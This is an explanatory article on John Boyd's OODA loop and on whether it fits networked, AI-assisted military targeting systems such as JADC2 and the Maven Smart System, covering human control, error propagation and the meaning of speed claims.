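# The OODA Loop in Networked Warfare and Human Control of AI-Enabled Targeting

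## The OODA loop and the question of scale

The OODA loop models decision-making in conflict as four repeated steps: observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and later a colonel in the US Air Force, worked on it from the mid-1970s until shortly before his death. He began by asking why one pilot outmanoeuvres another, then applied his answer to armies and whole societies. Armed forces now use the loop to justify networked targeting systems, in which sensors, software, staffs and weapons on many platforms find and strike targets together. Soldiers and scholars disagree about whether a model of one pilot's decisions holds for a system of that size. The answer bears on how much control people can keep over the attacks such a system helps to plan and carry out.

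### Boyd and the four steps

Boyd joined the Air Force in 1951 and flew F-86 Sabre fighters in the last months of the Korean War. He then taught at the Fighter Weapons School in Nevada. According to Air University, he had a standing 40-dollar bet that he could get into firing position behind any challenger within 40 seconds, and he never lost it. He also wrote the first manual on jet air combat and, with the mathematician Tom Christie, worked out a way to compare how well different aircraft manoeuvre at each speed and altitude. That work shaped the F-15 and F-16 fighters. After retiring in 1975, he turned to military history and presented his ideas in briefings, which he never stopped revising. Grant Hammond, who edited the briefing slides for publication as Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), had seen 19 versions. Because Boyd published almost nothing himself, much of the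 argument about the loop concerns what he meant.

In his early briefings, Boyd explained the loop through fights between the F-86 and the Soviet-built MiG-15. Robinson writes in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* that the two aircraft were roughly equal on paper. The MiG climbed and accelerated better, but the F-86 had a bubble canopy, which gave its pilot a wider view, and hydraulic controls, which Boyd compared to power steering in a car.

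Suppose a MiG comes in fast behind an F-86. The F-86 pilot observes the MiG by looking back through the canopy, then orients by working out what the sight means. Training and earlier fights suggest that the MiG is moving too fast to follow a hard turn and will fly past. The pilot decides to turn rather than dive, and acts by putting the aircraft into a hard turn. If the MiG overshoots, the F-86 pilot is now behind it, observes the new situation and starts the loop again. The MiG pilot has been going through the same steps, but has to respond to a turn that is already under way.

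The fight between the F-86 and the MiG illustrates the loop well but is weak evidence for it. Boyd was trying to explain why F-86 pilots had shot down about ten MiGs for every aircraft they lost, and Robinson, who once repeated that figure in a book, now rejects it. The later estimates he collects range from 8.2 to one down to nearly even. One pair of historians puts the ratio at 1.4 to one against two elite Soviet divisions and about nine to one against all other MiG pilots, which suggests that experience mattered a great deal. American pilots also caught many MiGs during take-off and landing, when there was no contest of decisions. Many MiG pilots were trying to stop bombers and had no reason to seek out the F-86.

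Boyd later denied that the loop began in Korea. In a reply to a critic in the early 1980s, he wrote that it came from flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17 prototypes. Osinga's introduction to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025) supports this. The YF-16 beat the YF-17 by far more than Boyd's calculations had predicted, because it could switch between manoeuvres more quickly. On either account, the model started with two pilots who could each see the opponent and each controlled a single aircraft.

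### The diagram of 1995

Boyd never drew the circle with four boxes that most readers know as the OODA loop, according to Brown and Osinga. But the way he talked about the loop lent itself to that picture. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* notes that as late as 1989 he was still describing four steps in a line. His own drawing first appeared in 1995, in a short briefing called "The Essence of Winning and Losing". He mailed a pencil draft to his associate Chet Richards, who turned it into a computer graphic. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Richards remembers that they argued most about the arrows inside the orientation box.

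In Boyd's drawing of the OODA loop, observation is on the left and takes in outside information, changing circumstances and the effects of one's own actions. It feeds orientation, a large box in which five things interact: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and taking ideas apart and recombining them. Orientation feeds decision, which Boyd also labelled "hypothesis", and decision feeds action, which he also labelled "test". Feedback runs from the later steps to observation. A printing error cut off part of the drawing in the 2018 edition of Boyd's slides, which Air University's *Errata* corrects.

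Boyd added two more arrows, both labelled "implicit guidance and control". Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes one as running directly from orientation to observation and the other from orientation to action.

The arrow to observation means that orientation shapes what people notice. A pilot who expects an attack from behind looks behind. An analyst who already believes that a house is a headquarters may see every visitor as a fighter, and each visitor then seems to confirm the belief. Better sensors do not correct this error, because it lies in how the analyst interprets the sensor data.

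The arrow to action means that a trained response can bypass explicit decision. A pilot who has practised the hard turn hundreds of times makes it without weighing the alternatives. In *Looped back in* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Air Force officer Dave Lyle compares this to a reflex. The reflex is only as good as the orientation behind it, so in a situation that only superficially resembles the training, the same habit quickly leads to a mistake.

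Lyle also draws attention to the word "test". In Boyd's account, people sometimes act in order to understand a situation. This is sensible for a pilot trying a turn, but harder to accept when the action is a missile strike and the hypothesis is that the people in a car are combatants, because nobody can undo the strike if the hypothesis is wrong.

Osinga concludes that the loop is more a model of how people and organisations learn and adapt than a model of decision-making. That is a fair reading of the 1995 drawing, but it does not justify everything that armed forces have based on the loop. Robinson judges that the final version has had little influence compared with the earlier idea, and Lyle, who admires Boyd, complains that the US defence community spent most of two decades using the wrong picture.

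### Getting inside an opponent's loop

Many people take Boyd's best-known phrase, "getting inside" an opponent's loop, to mean going through the four steps faster. The historian Martin van Creveld compared the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two the other side makes. In 1996 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made the idea official in *Joint Vision 2010*, which promised American forces "OODA-loop dominance" through much quicker decisions.

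Boyd gave this reading some support. In his slides he recommended a faster tempo than the opponent's, meaning that a force should complete its decision cycles more quickly than the other side. But he explained on the same slide that such activity "will make us appear ambiguous (unpredictable)", so that opponents can no longer form a picture that fits what is happening to them. The target is the opponent's orientation, and Boyd treated speed as one way to reach it, along with surprise, deception and irregular rhythm.

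Boyd wanted a fighter aircraft that could lose energy quickly as well as gain it, because a pilot who suddenly slows down can force a pursuer to overshoot. The slower aircraft wins by creating a situation that the faster one cannot handle. Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, likewise credit Boyd with stressing relative tempo rather than simply acting faster. Osinga adds that tempo has to vary, because an opponent can learn a constant pace, and that raw speed matters most in tactical fights and much less in strategy.

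The two readings imply different designs for a targeting system. Every pause for checking is a drawback if the aim is speed, but some of those pauses help the system do its job if the aim is to keep one's own orientation sound while the opponent's fails.

### Targeting, software and the human role

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces often list the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The cycle resembles Boyd's loop, but a pilot in a cockpit performs every step of the loop alone. In a large targeting operation, a drone crew may collect the images, analysts elsewhere interpret them, a commander approves the attack and another crew carries it out.

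Software can be used in this cycle in two main ways. An AI decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets or actions, and a person decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lisa Ling's *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare* (2024) gives an example of each.

Ling's decision-support example is Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza. She cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which says Lavender recommends people as targets based on their communications, social media connections and how often they change address. A human then decides separately whether to strike. Her autonomous example is Aegis, a US Navy system that defends ships. Once its crew has set it to "weapons free", Aegis can detect and destroy an aircraft without anyone intervening. Ling says it uses no AI. It applies one simple criterion, whether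 the aircraft is sending a signal that identifies it as civilian, and it keeps logs that investigators can check.

Comparing Aegis with Lavender distinguishes autonomy from AI, which people often conflate. Aegis can operate autonomously without AI, while Lavender uses AI to influence who is killed but does not fire weapons itself. Ling finds accountability easier with Aegis because outsiders cannot inspect the logic Lavender uses to sift a mass of information.

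Three common labels describe where the person stands:

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves.
- With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system attacks without approval or supervision.

The "loop" in these phrases is the machine's control process, which isn't necessarily Boyd's loop. Lavender, as the campaign describes it, has a human in the loop, while Aegis has a human on the loop when a crew watches it run in automatic mode.

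These labels do not describe what the person understands. An officer who studies the evidence for an hour and an officer who approves after a few seconds are both in the loop, which is why accounts of meaningful human control require more than a place in the sequence. Human decisions can also be unsound. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after mistaking the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system had recorded that the aircraft was climbing, which contradicted what members of the crew reported. In Boyd's terms, the error was in the crew's orientation, since the sensors had observed correctly.

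Software now also shapes orientation. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, describes a shift from the pilot's own training and experience to software that merges data from many sources and identifies patterns, and then towards machine-learning models that continuously update a picture of the situation and the adversary. A person may therefore still make the formal decision after a program has determined much of how the situation appears to them.

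### Ling's question

Ling has first-hand experience of such systems. She joined the US Army in 1991, trained as a medic, moved into computer work and later became a technical sergeant in the Air Force. Her communications unit became part of the drone programme when it joined a unit that hosted the Distributed Common Ground System, a worldwide network that gathers and analyses data from aircraft such as the U-2 and the Reaper drone. She asks whether Boyd's loop can scale "from an individually situated perspective" to a framework that protects civilian life when a multi-platform, multi-domain weapon system uses it.

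She accepts that the loop suits the cockpit, where a pilot in a dogfight has good reason to compress decisions because each one may decide whether the pilot lives. As a nurse she used similar tools to sort patients after mass-casualty events, when there was no time for anything else. Much of targeting is different. The F-86 pilot already knew that the MiG was hostile and had to work out what it would do next. An analyst watching a street through a drone's camera often has to establish whether the person on the screen is a combatant, and if the analyst is wrong, someone else dies. Some targeting, such as defending a ship against an incoming missile, is as urgent as a dogfight, so the objection applies less strongly there.

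Ling's history is open to challenge. She presents the loop as the method Boyd used in his own cockpit, but his note about the prototype tests contradicts this. She also writes that the loop became codified doctrine for raising the kill ratio, which is too narrow an account of its influence. Her question does not depend on either claim, but it combines three questions that may have different answers.

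The OODA loop may not describe a networked targeting system. Boyd's pilot had one body, one viewpoint and one purpose, while a network has many observers and possibly no one who sees what all of them see. Greenwood and Hoffman, who are sympathetic to Boyd, similarly argue that one individual's cycle of thought is a poor picture of strategy, because commanders, allies, staffs and specialists produce it together.

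How well the OODA loop guides the design of such a system is a separate question from how accurately it describes one. Even an accurate model can mislead designers who adopt the four-step circle and its lesson of speed but leave out orientation, while a loose description can still be a useful guide. An assessment of the loop as a design guide must also consider Boyd's own advice on organisations, including his 1987 briefing on command and control, and not only the slogans that others drew from him.

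A network might fit Boyd's model closely and outpace every opponent while the people inside it understand less and less of what they approve. An officer may have full authority to refuse a target nomination (a proposal by a person or a program to attack a particular object or person) but lack the time or the evidence to know when to refuse.

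## How a networked targeting system divides the loop among machines and people

The US armed forces have spent about thirty years building networks that divide the loop among many people and machines, mostly by connecting systems designed to work separately.

### From separate systems to a network

In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for what they called network-centric warfare. They said a force gains more from linking its ships, aircraft and units than from improving each one separately, because linked units can act on what the others have seen.

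The equipment of the time fell far short of that. Ling remembers that in many places the Army's computers were not connected to the Air Force's, and that logging another service on to a network could be difficult. As late as 1997, many officers used America Online accounts for military business.

The Distributed Common Ground System, which her unit joined after the attacks of September 2001, was an early working network of the new kind. The Air Force classes it as a weapon system, the AN/GSQ-272 Sentinel, although it does not fire weapons. Its staff send their analysis to whichever "customers" need it. An analyst there may supply part of the case for a strike without choosing the target or knowing what else the commander has seen.

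Ling calls the larger structure that has grown up since then the "Kill Cloud". She includes sensors, weapons and databases around the world, along with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that store and process the data. She also tells a story about data collected for one purpose serving another. When the Army issued travel credit cards, supervisors who could not find a young private learned to call the card administrator and ask where the private had last used the card. The term "Kill Cloud" has no clear boundary, so it is too broad to help an investigator trace a particular strike, but it does convey that a targeting network can draw on records that nobody created for targeting.

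Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which the Pentagon launched in 2019, is the current attempt to connect all the services. It is a concept that guides many programmes rather than a single product. The strategy aims to let US forces act inside an adversary's decision cycle, and the Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) makes "information and decision advantage" a top priority. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Announces Classified JADC2 Implementation Plan, Unclassified Strategy*, the plan relies on AI to extract and combine data directly from sensors, and on training so that lower-level commanders can make decisions when they need to.

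In *Decision Advantage and Initiative*, Price (2024) finds that the JADC2 planning documents are built around Boyd's OODA loop and rest on the assumption that forces must act faster and on fuller information. Price, who teaches at the Air Force's staff college and accepts the loop as a model, points out that Boyd himself challenged that assumption.

One of those documents gives the cycle as "understand, decide, direct, employ, assess". "Understand" combines Boyd's "observe" and "orient". His "act" has become "direct" and "employ", because the officer who directs a strike is no longer the person who employs the weapon.

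### Chains, webs and what auditors found

In a fixed chain, one sensor feeds one weapon by a set route, as when a radar reports only to its own artillery battery. The people in the chain know the equipment well, including how often it is wrong. But the battery loses its source of targets if the radar fails, and an aircraft in a better position to attack cannot use the radar's data.

In a web, any sensor can supply data to any weapon. Vergun (2022) describes this as the aim of JADC2 in *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control*. The Pentagon compares JADC2 to Uber, whose software matches passengers with drivers, according to USNI News' *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022).

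Connecting sensors to weapons quickly becomes harder as the number of types grows. With twenty types of sensor and ten types of weapon, engineers who build a separate link for each pair need 200 links, while a common data format needs only 30 connections, one for each type. This is why much of the work on JADC2 concerns data formats and access rules.

A web also makes it harder for an officer to judge the evidence. In a chain, the officer learns from experience how far to trust one radar, but in a web the next target may come from a sensor the officer has never worked with. That target may look the same on the screen as one from a familiar sensor.

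The Pentagon has since backed away from the most ambitious version. A senior Air Force official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that people now largely regard connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) also lists the 12 functions that planners settled on in October 2024. They include generating courses of action and selecting the best ones, which takes the systems well into Boyd's "decide" step.

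Official audits show that the network is far from complete. In its 2023 audit, GAO found that the Pentagon had not determined which existing and future capabilities it needed, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon has not yet defined capabilities needed to achieve JADC2, GAO says*. For the 2025 audit, GAO interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. It found that the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation and that the Pentagon had no framework for measuring progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to JADC2.

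GAO also described what it called "swivel chair" analysis, in which analysts at an operations centre take data from several displays and type them by hand into another system, partly because the sources have different formats and levels of secrecy. GAO made three recommendations and lists them all as still open.

Links with allies have similar gaps. The DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) reported that the United States shares classified information with its partners through separate networks. The strategy called for each approved partner to see and act on data from every other partner's command system. The Army's new command network still needs a detailed schedule for delivery to units and a long-term cost estimate, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army Network Modernization* (Edwards, 2026).

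### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The Maven Smart System, one large part of this network, is in daily use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. At the time, drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main industry partner.

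The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven puts data from many sources on a single map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had 179 sources in 2024 and has more now. Vision models, trained to recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the weapons available, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

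Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take "eight or nine systems", and that people moved detections between them by hand. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that by September the figure was "six, eight, ten", so it is clearly an estimate. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, says analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing them. The old arrangement was wasteful, but each transfer also gave someone a chance to notice a mistake or make a new one.

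Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added later and let users question the data in ordinary English. According to a former technology chief of Maven, they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Another function helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should discuss such tools separately, because criticism of one type does not always apply to another. If a vision model in Maven labels a bus as a missile launcher, for example, an analyst can compare the label with the picture. But if a language model misreads a hundred reports and produces a fluent summary, the analyst has to go back to the reports to find the error.

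Anthropic's Claude was the first language model in Maven. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and Anthropic went to court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would go into Maven. The text on an officer's screen may therefore come from a different model with different weaknesses, even though the screen looks the same.

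Maven has spread quickly. It reportedly had just over 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. The journalist Katrina Manson says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command and some NATO allies use it. The Marine Corps is widening access under a licence that took effect on 1 October, Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

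Many of Maven's new users probably have little to do with strikes. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes the system's expansion into supply, readiness and budgeting.

Responsibility for the system has also moved. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, produced the vision models, while the Pentagon's AI office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary put the AI office in charge of the whole system and ordered officials to make the system a permanent programme. The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the office to publish more about its work, as it used to do.

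### What the speed figures measure

Officials cite speed as Maven's main benefit, but most of the published figures are counts of targets or staff. The clearest claim about time comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, "into seconds". In the same statement, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), he said that humans would always make the final decision. Cooper was writing during a war and did not specify the processes. A search of drone footage may now take seconds, but the full process from first seeing a target to striking it could take longer.

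CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the best-known result, from the exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. However, an exercise does not reproduce the confusion of an invasion, and the 20 do not include the engineers and agency staff elsewhere who build the software and train its models.

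Other figures measure how many targets a force can handle in a day:

- Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting methods from a Pentagon experiment.
- The 18th Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during a real operation, and its officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000.
- Manson puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media (2026).
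- In the war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

These figures are hard to compare because "processing" a target may mean anything from checking a label to preparing a strike. They are also a poor guide to how long each target takes. If a target takes six hours from detection to strike and the staff can handle 100 at once, the force can strike 400 a day. If the staff learn to handle 200 at once, that rises to 800 a day, although each target still takes six hours.

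The difference between time per target and targets per day matters for the claim that Maven puts a force inside an opponent's decision cycle. A mobile launcher that moves every two hours will escape a six-hour targeting process, however many other targets the force strikes that day. A high daily total is most useful against a long list of fixed targets, such as buildings.

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports the more ambitious goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. None of these figures measures how many targets the system or its users got wrong.

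### One target through the network

*AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), published by the news site OODA Loop, describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. An AI program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The exercise shows the basic sequence, but nobody had to consider whether people were inside the tank or lived near it.

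War involves more steps. The table below follows an imaginary truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher and has stopped near some houses.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what does it | OODA step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Light, radar echoes and radio signals | Drone video, a radar image and a recorded radio call | Sensors, their crews and the staff who choose where to look | Observe |
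| Fusion | The three records, with times and locations | One truck on a shared map | Software, with analysts sorting out conflicts | Observe, orient |
| Detection and labelling | The images | A box around the truck and the label "launcher" | A vision model, then an analyst who confirms or corrects | Observe, orient |
| Target nomination | The label, the truck's movements and the commander's priorities | A proposal to attack the truck | An analyst or a program | Orient |
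| Intelligence and legal review | The proposal, the evidence and information about nearby civilians | Advice on whether an attack would be lawful, and under what limits | Intelligence staff and military lawyers | Orient |
| Approval | The proposal and the advice | Yes, no or a request for more evidence | A commander or an officer with delegated authority | Decide |
| Matching to a weapon | The truck's location and the weapons available | A ranked list, then a choice | An algorithm ranks and an officer chooses | Decide |
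| Strike | Coordinates, timing and limits | An explosion at a particular place | The crew of a launcher or aircraft | Act |
| Assessment | New images and signals | A judgement of what the strike hit and whether to repeat it | Sensors, software and analysts | Observe |

The order can vary. A vision model may examine the drone video before any software combines it with the radar image. Officers often choose a weapon before the final approval, because the likely harm to the people in the houses depends on the size of the explosion. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, according to CSIS, the user selects a target and then compares weapons on criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS's examples don't include harm to the people in the houses, which somebody still has to assess.

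Wood and colleagues say that decision-support software mainly serves observing and orienting, but also helps with deciding by ranking the options. This is a fair summary, though the amount of interpretation involved in observing and orienting is easy to underestimate. Fusion, for example, is a judgement that the vehicle in the video, the object in the radar image and the source of the radio call are the same truck. If there were actually two trucks, the map would still show one, with all three pieces of evidence against it, and the case would look stronger than it is.

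Labelling is also partly orientation. The closest thing a vision model has to a pilot's previous experience is its training data, images that people elsewhere labelled, perhaps years earlier and in a different landscape. An analyst who sees the word "launcher" on the screen therefore starts from an interpretation that other people helped to form, and may not know who they were or which images they labelled.

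The software keeps changing. The 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that it produced 62 updates in ten months of a recent deployment, or about one every five days. Quick changes let soldiers fix faults and add what they need, but what an officer learned last month about the system's reliability may no longer be true.

The pilot of an F-86 saw the MiG, judged what it would do, chose the turn and made it. In the strike on the truck, these steps are split among people in several organizations. The Air Force may fly the drone, an intelligence agency may have trained the vision model, a company maintains the software, a joint headquarters approves the attack and an Army crew fires the rocket. The analyst who watched the video may doubt the label but cannot cancel the strike. The lawyer knows the rules and has read the file but may not have seen the video. The commander has the authority but probably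 sees only a summary. The rocket crew can refuse to fire but has only coordinates to go on. A doubt will stop the attack only if it reaches someone with the power to stop it before the crew fires.

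## Criticisms of applying the loop to networks, and the replies

Most criticism of applying the OODA loop to networks starts from the fact that a pilot can act on a doubt immediately, while an analyst has to pass it on.

### Many loops and the messages between them

Pietrucha (2016), an Air Force electronic warfare officer with 156 combat missions, argues in *Living With Fog and Friction* that when several people share the four steps, the loop becomes a network of loops, connected by messages instead of one person's thinking. An enemy can delay those messages, cut them or plant false ones.

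According to Pietrucha, people also judge distant evidence less well, because the brain is very good at filtering out errors from its own senses but much worse at filtering out bad data from elsewhere. A pilot who is unsure of a shape in the sky can turn for a better view, while a commander who is unsure of a yellow box marked "launcher" has to ask someone else about it.

Pietrucha adds that a flight of four fighters gets nearly all the information it needs from its own sensors and nearby units. In his experience, higher command never helped solve an immediate tactical problem but often imposed restrictions that prevented aircrews from acting. This is one officer's account, and some of the restrictions may have been meant to protect people on the ground.

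Boyd had made a similar complaint about headquarters in *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a 1987 briefing that Chet Richards and Chuck Spinney edited for a 2026 edition. The briefing begins with failures, including the evacuation of Saigon in 1975, the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 and two command exercises. The armed forces had responded by asking for more sensors, computers, satellites and fusion centres. Boyd objected, in a passage that Price quotes, that this thinking "emphasizes hardware as the solution".

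Boyd's alternative relied on what people who have trained together understand without being told. If a unit knows what its commander wants, it needs fewer messages, and an enemy who cuts the link does less damage. Spinuzzi (2015), in a commentary on Boyd's slides, quotes his warning that without a common direction there can be neither "harmony of effort" nor initiative. Boyd wanted to replace "command and control" with "appreciation and leadership". By appreciation he meant that commanders should follow what their subordinates are doing without directing every step.

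In the 1987 briefing, Boyd wrote that the OODA loop could be thought of as the command-and-control loop, so he applied it to organisations himself. It would therefore be unfair for critics to say that he was describing only pilots, or for admirers to blame the extension entirely on others.

Price uses the briefing to argue that JADC2 depends on trust, education and shared experience as much as on data standards. But he thinks Boyd went too far in dismissing technology. Radar aircraft such as the E-3 Sentry gave commanders much better information, and Price doubts that many Americans would willingly go to war without these aircraft.

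Boyd's answer works best for a crew or a battalion whose members have trained together. The people involved in the strike on the truck may never have met, and they use software that its developers may update every few days. Shared orientation also has a drawback in targeting, because a military lawyer or a second analyst is useful partly because they start from different assumptions. Members of the USS *Vincennes* crew shared a mistaken picture of the approaching aircraft. Pietrucha's objection therefore still holds for a network like JADC2, where trust can replace some messages but not the ones that carry evidence or doubt.

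### Weak points and scale

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, is more concerned with the number of parts. A pilot's loop is closed in the sense that the pilot's own actions largely determine what the pilot sees next. Daniels argues that many operators working at different paces form an open system of interdependent parts, which has more vulnerable points as it grows. Pressure to act quickly makes this worse, because bad information can influence a decision before anyone checks it.

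The risk of error accumulates with each handover, as a rough calculation shows. The strike on the truck had nine steps and therefore eight handovers. If each handover conveys the important information correctly 98 times in 100, all eight will succeed only about 85 times in 100. If a second route is equally reliable and independent of the first, both will fail only about twice in 100.

Engineers build webs of sensors and weapons partly to provide alternative routes for data. But two routes that use the same satellite are not independent, and extra routes do not correct false data. If a decoy fools a drone's camera, every link will carry the same mistake.

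Some defenders of the loop reply that well-organised forces nest short cycles inside long ones. In the slides Hammond later edited, Boyd gave each level of an organisation its own cycle, quicker at the bottom and slower at the top, and wanted the quick cycles to fit within the slow ones. A gun crew corrects its aim in seconds, while a brigade revises its plan over several hours. If the crew loses contact with the brigade, it can carry on for a while because it knows the plan. Price contrasts small Ukrainian units, which innovated rapidly, with the slow, centralised Russian forces, although he notes that Ukraine also benefited from American intelligence and weapons.

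Nested cycles describe a chain of command well, but they don't fit shared services. A single vision model may serve many headquarters at once, and a drone crew may collect images for several of them. Mathematical models of linked cycles can address how the pace of one cycle affects another, but errors can spread even when every cycle runs at the right pace. If the vision model mistakes a type of water tanker for a launcher, the same false label can appear in every headquarters that uses the model.

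*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) describes a related danger called a fragility trap. A force tunes its software to produce decisions quickly under familiar conditions. When something unexpected happens, the software does not recognise it and keeps recommending actions at the same speed.

They propose "antifragile" systems, which improve after shocks instead of just surviving them. Such a system needs a memory of what went wrong, spare capacity, and small shocks that its designers introduce on purpose. In an exercise, for example, organisers could cut a link or insert a false report and see who notices. Pietrucha also wants forces to practise working with missing information. This is sound advice for exercises, but in real targeting the shock may be a strike on the wrong people, who are not helped by later improvements.

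The defenders reply with nesting and spare routes, which reduce the risk Daniels describes but do not remove it. These measures protect a force much better against lost contact than against a shared error. The four-step diagram does not help designers find either weakness, because it shows no links between people or machines.

### Faster than whom?

Pietrucha doubts that it makes sense to compare the speed of the two sides' decision cycles. When the Air Force adopted "superior decision speed" as a goal in 2015, he asked, "superior to what?" A commander who follows a prepared plan has few decisions left and can make them quickly, but has little room to change course. A commander who keeps more options open may need more time. The enemy has different aims and methods, and so needs different information.

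Daniels adds that talk of outpacing an enemy's loop can lead commanders to assume the enemy thinks as they do and knows what they know.

Suppose a targeting cell approves 40 strikes a day while an insurgent group carries out one attack a month. The cell then approves 1,200 strikes for every insurgent attack. No one can tell from that ratio whether the next attack will succeed, and the insurgents may not care how quickly the cell works.

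The two sides' speeds can be compared when their actions affect the same event. For example, a force has to strike a mobile launcher before it moves, and a ship's crew has to respond to an incoming missile before it hits.

Price offers a broader reply based on initiative, which he defines as one side's power to move freely while limiting the other's options, gained through timely decision and action. Price's chess players, unlike van Creveld's, take turns, but one feels forced to make a move they would rather avoid. The other holds the initiative without moving any faster. Price also warns that a side can believe it has the initiative when it does not.

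"Faster than the enemy" is therefore a clear standard for hitting a particular launcher or stopping a particular missile, but it is very vague when applied to a whole force. Officials who claim that a network gives them decision advantage should specify which enemy action they expect to beat and how long that action takes.

### Speed, quality and timing

Daniels argues that a quick decision is worth little if it is poor or comes at the wrong moment. A force may gain more by waiting until its advantage is greatest. A force that rushes through its own cycle can lose track of what the adversary is doing.

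Pietrucha draws an analogy with flying, where a pilot does not get inside an opponent's turn simply by going faster, because the faster of two aircraft often has the wider turning circle, other things being equal. He also thinks planners focus on the information going into a decision because they can buy sensors and networks. The quality of the decision depends heavily on training, which is harder to sell. Even an instant decision achieves little if the order takes an hour to reach the people who must carry it out.

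Boyd's defenders, including Osinga, agree that the loop is about more than speed. Boyd's 1987 slides even list rapidity, along with ambiguity, deception and mistrust, among the things that increase friction, so hurrying can slow a force down.

Some defenders of the loop say that its critics misread Boyd. In Armed Forces Journal, Lyle complained that people use the wrong picture of the loop. He was replying to Kevin Benson and Steven Rotkoff, two retired Army colonels who had urged the US forces to give it up. Greenwood and Hoffman likewise say that some Army critics considered only the simple four-step version.

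This reply defends Boyd better than it defends his model. The official documents that promised "OODA-loop dominance" relied on the simple version of the loop, and people build systems from official documents. The model is at least a poor teaching tool if trained officers keep misreading it in the same way for decades.

A better argument for speed is that it can leave people more time to decide. Price quotes an official at US Northern Command who said of a new AI tool that "the human now can have more time and more options". Suppose a staff has an hour in which to strike the truck and usually spends 50 minutes gathering data. If software cuts that to ten minutes, the staff has 50 minutes for judgement instead of ten. But a commander could also use the extra 40 minutes to process four more trucks, so whether the staff gets more time for judgement depends on the commander's priorities.

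Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, published by the US National Defense University, use an expanded loop from 2011 that adds "disposition", the biases and experience people bring to observation, and "consequence", the lasting effects that shape later decisions. They argue that the situation now changes during a decision cycle. A quick decision based on one snapshot may be out of date by the time someone carries it out, while a slow one may miss its opportunity.

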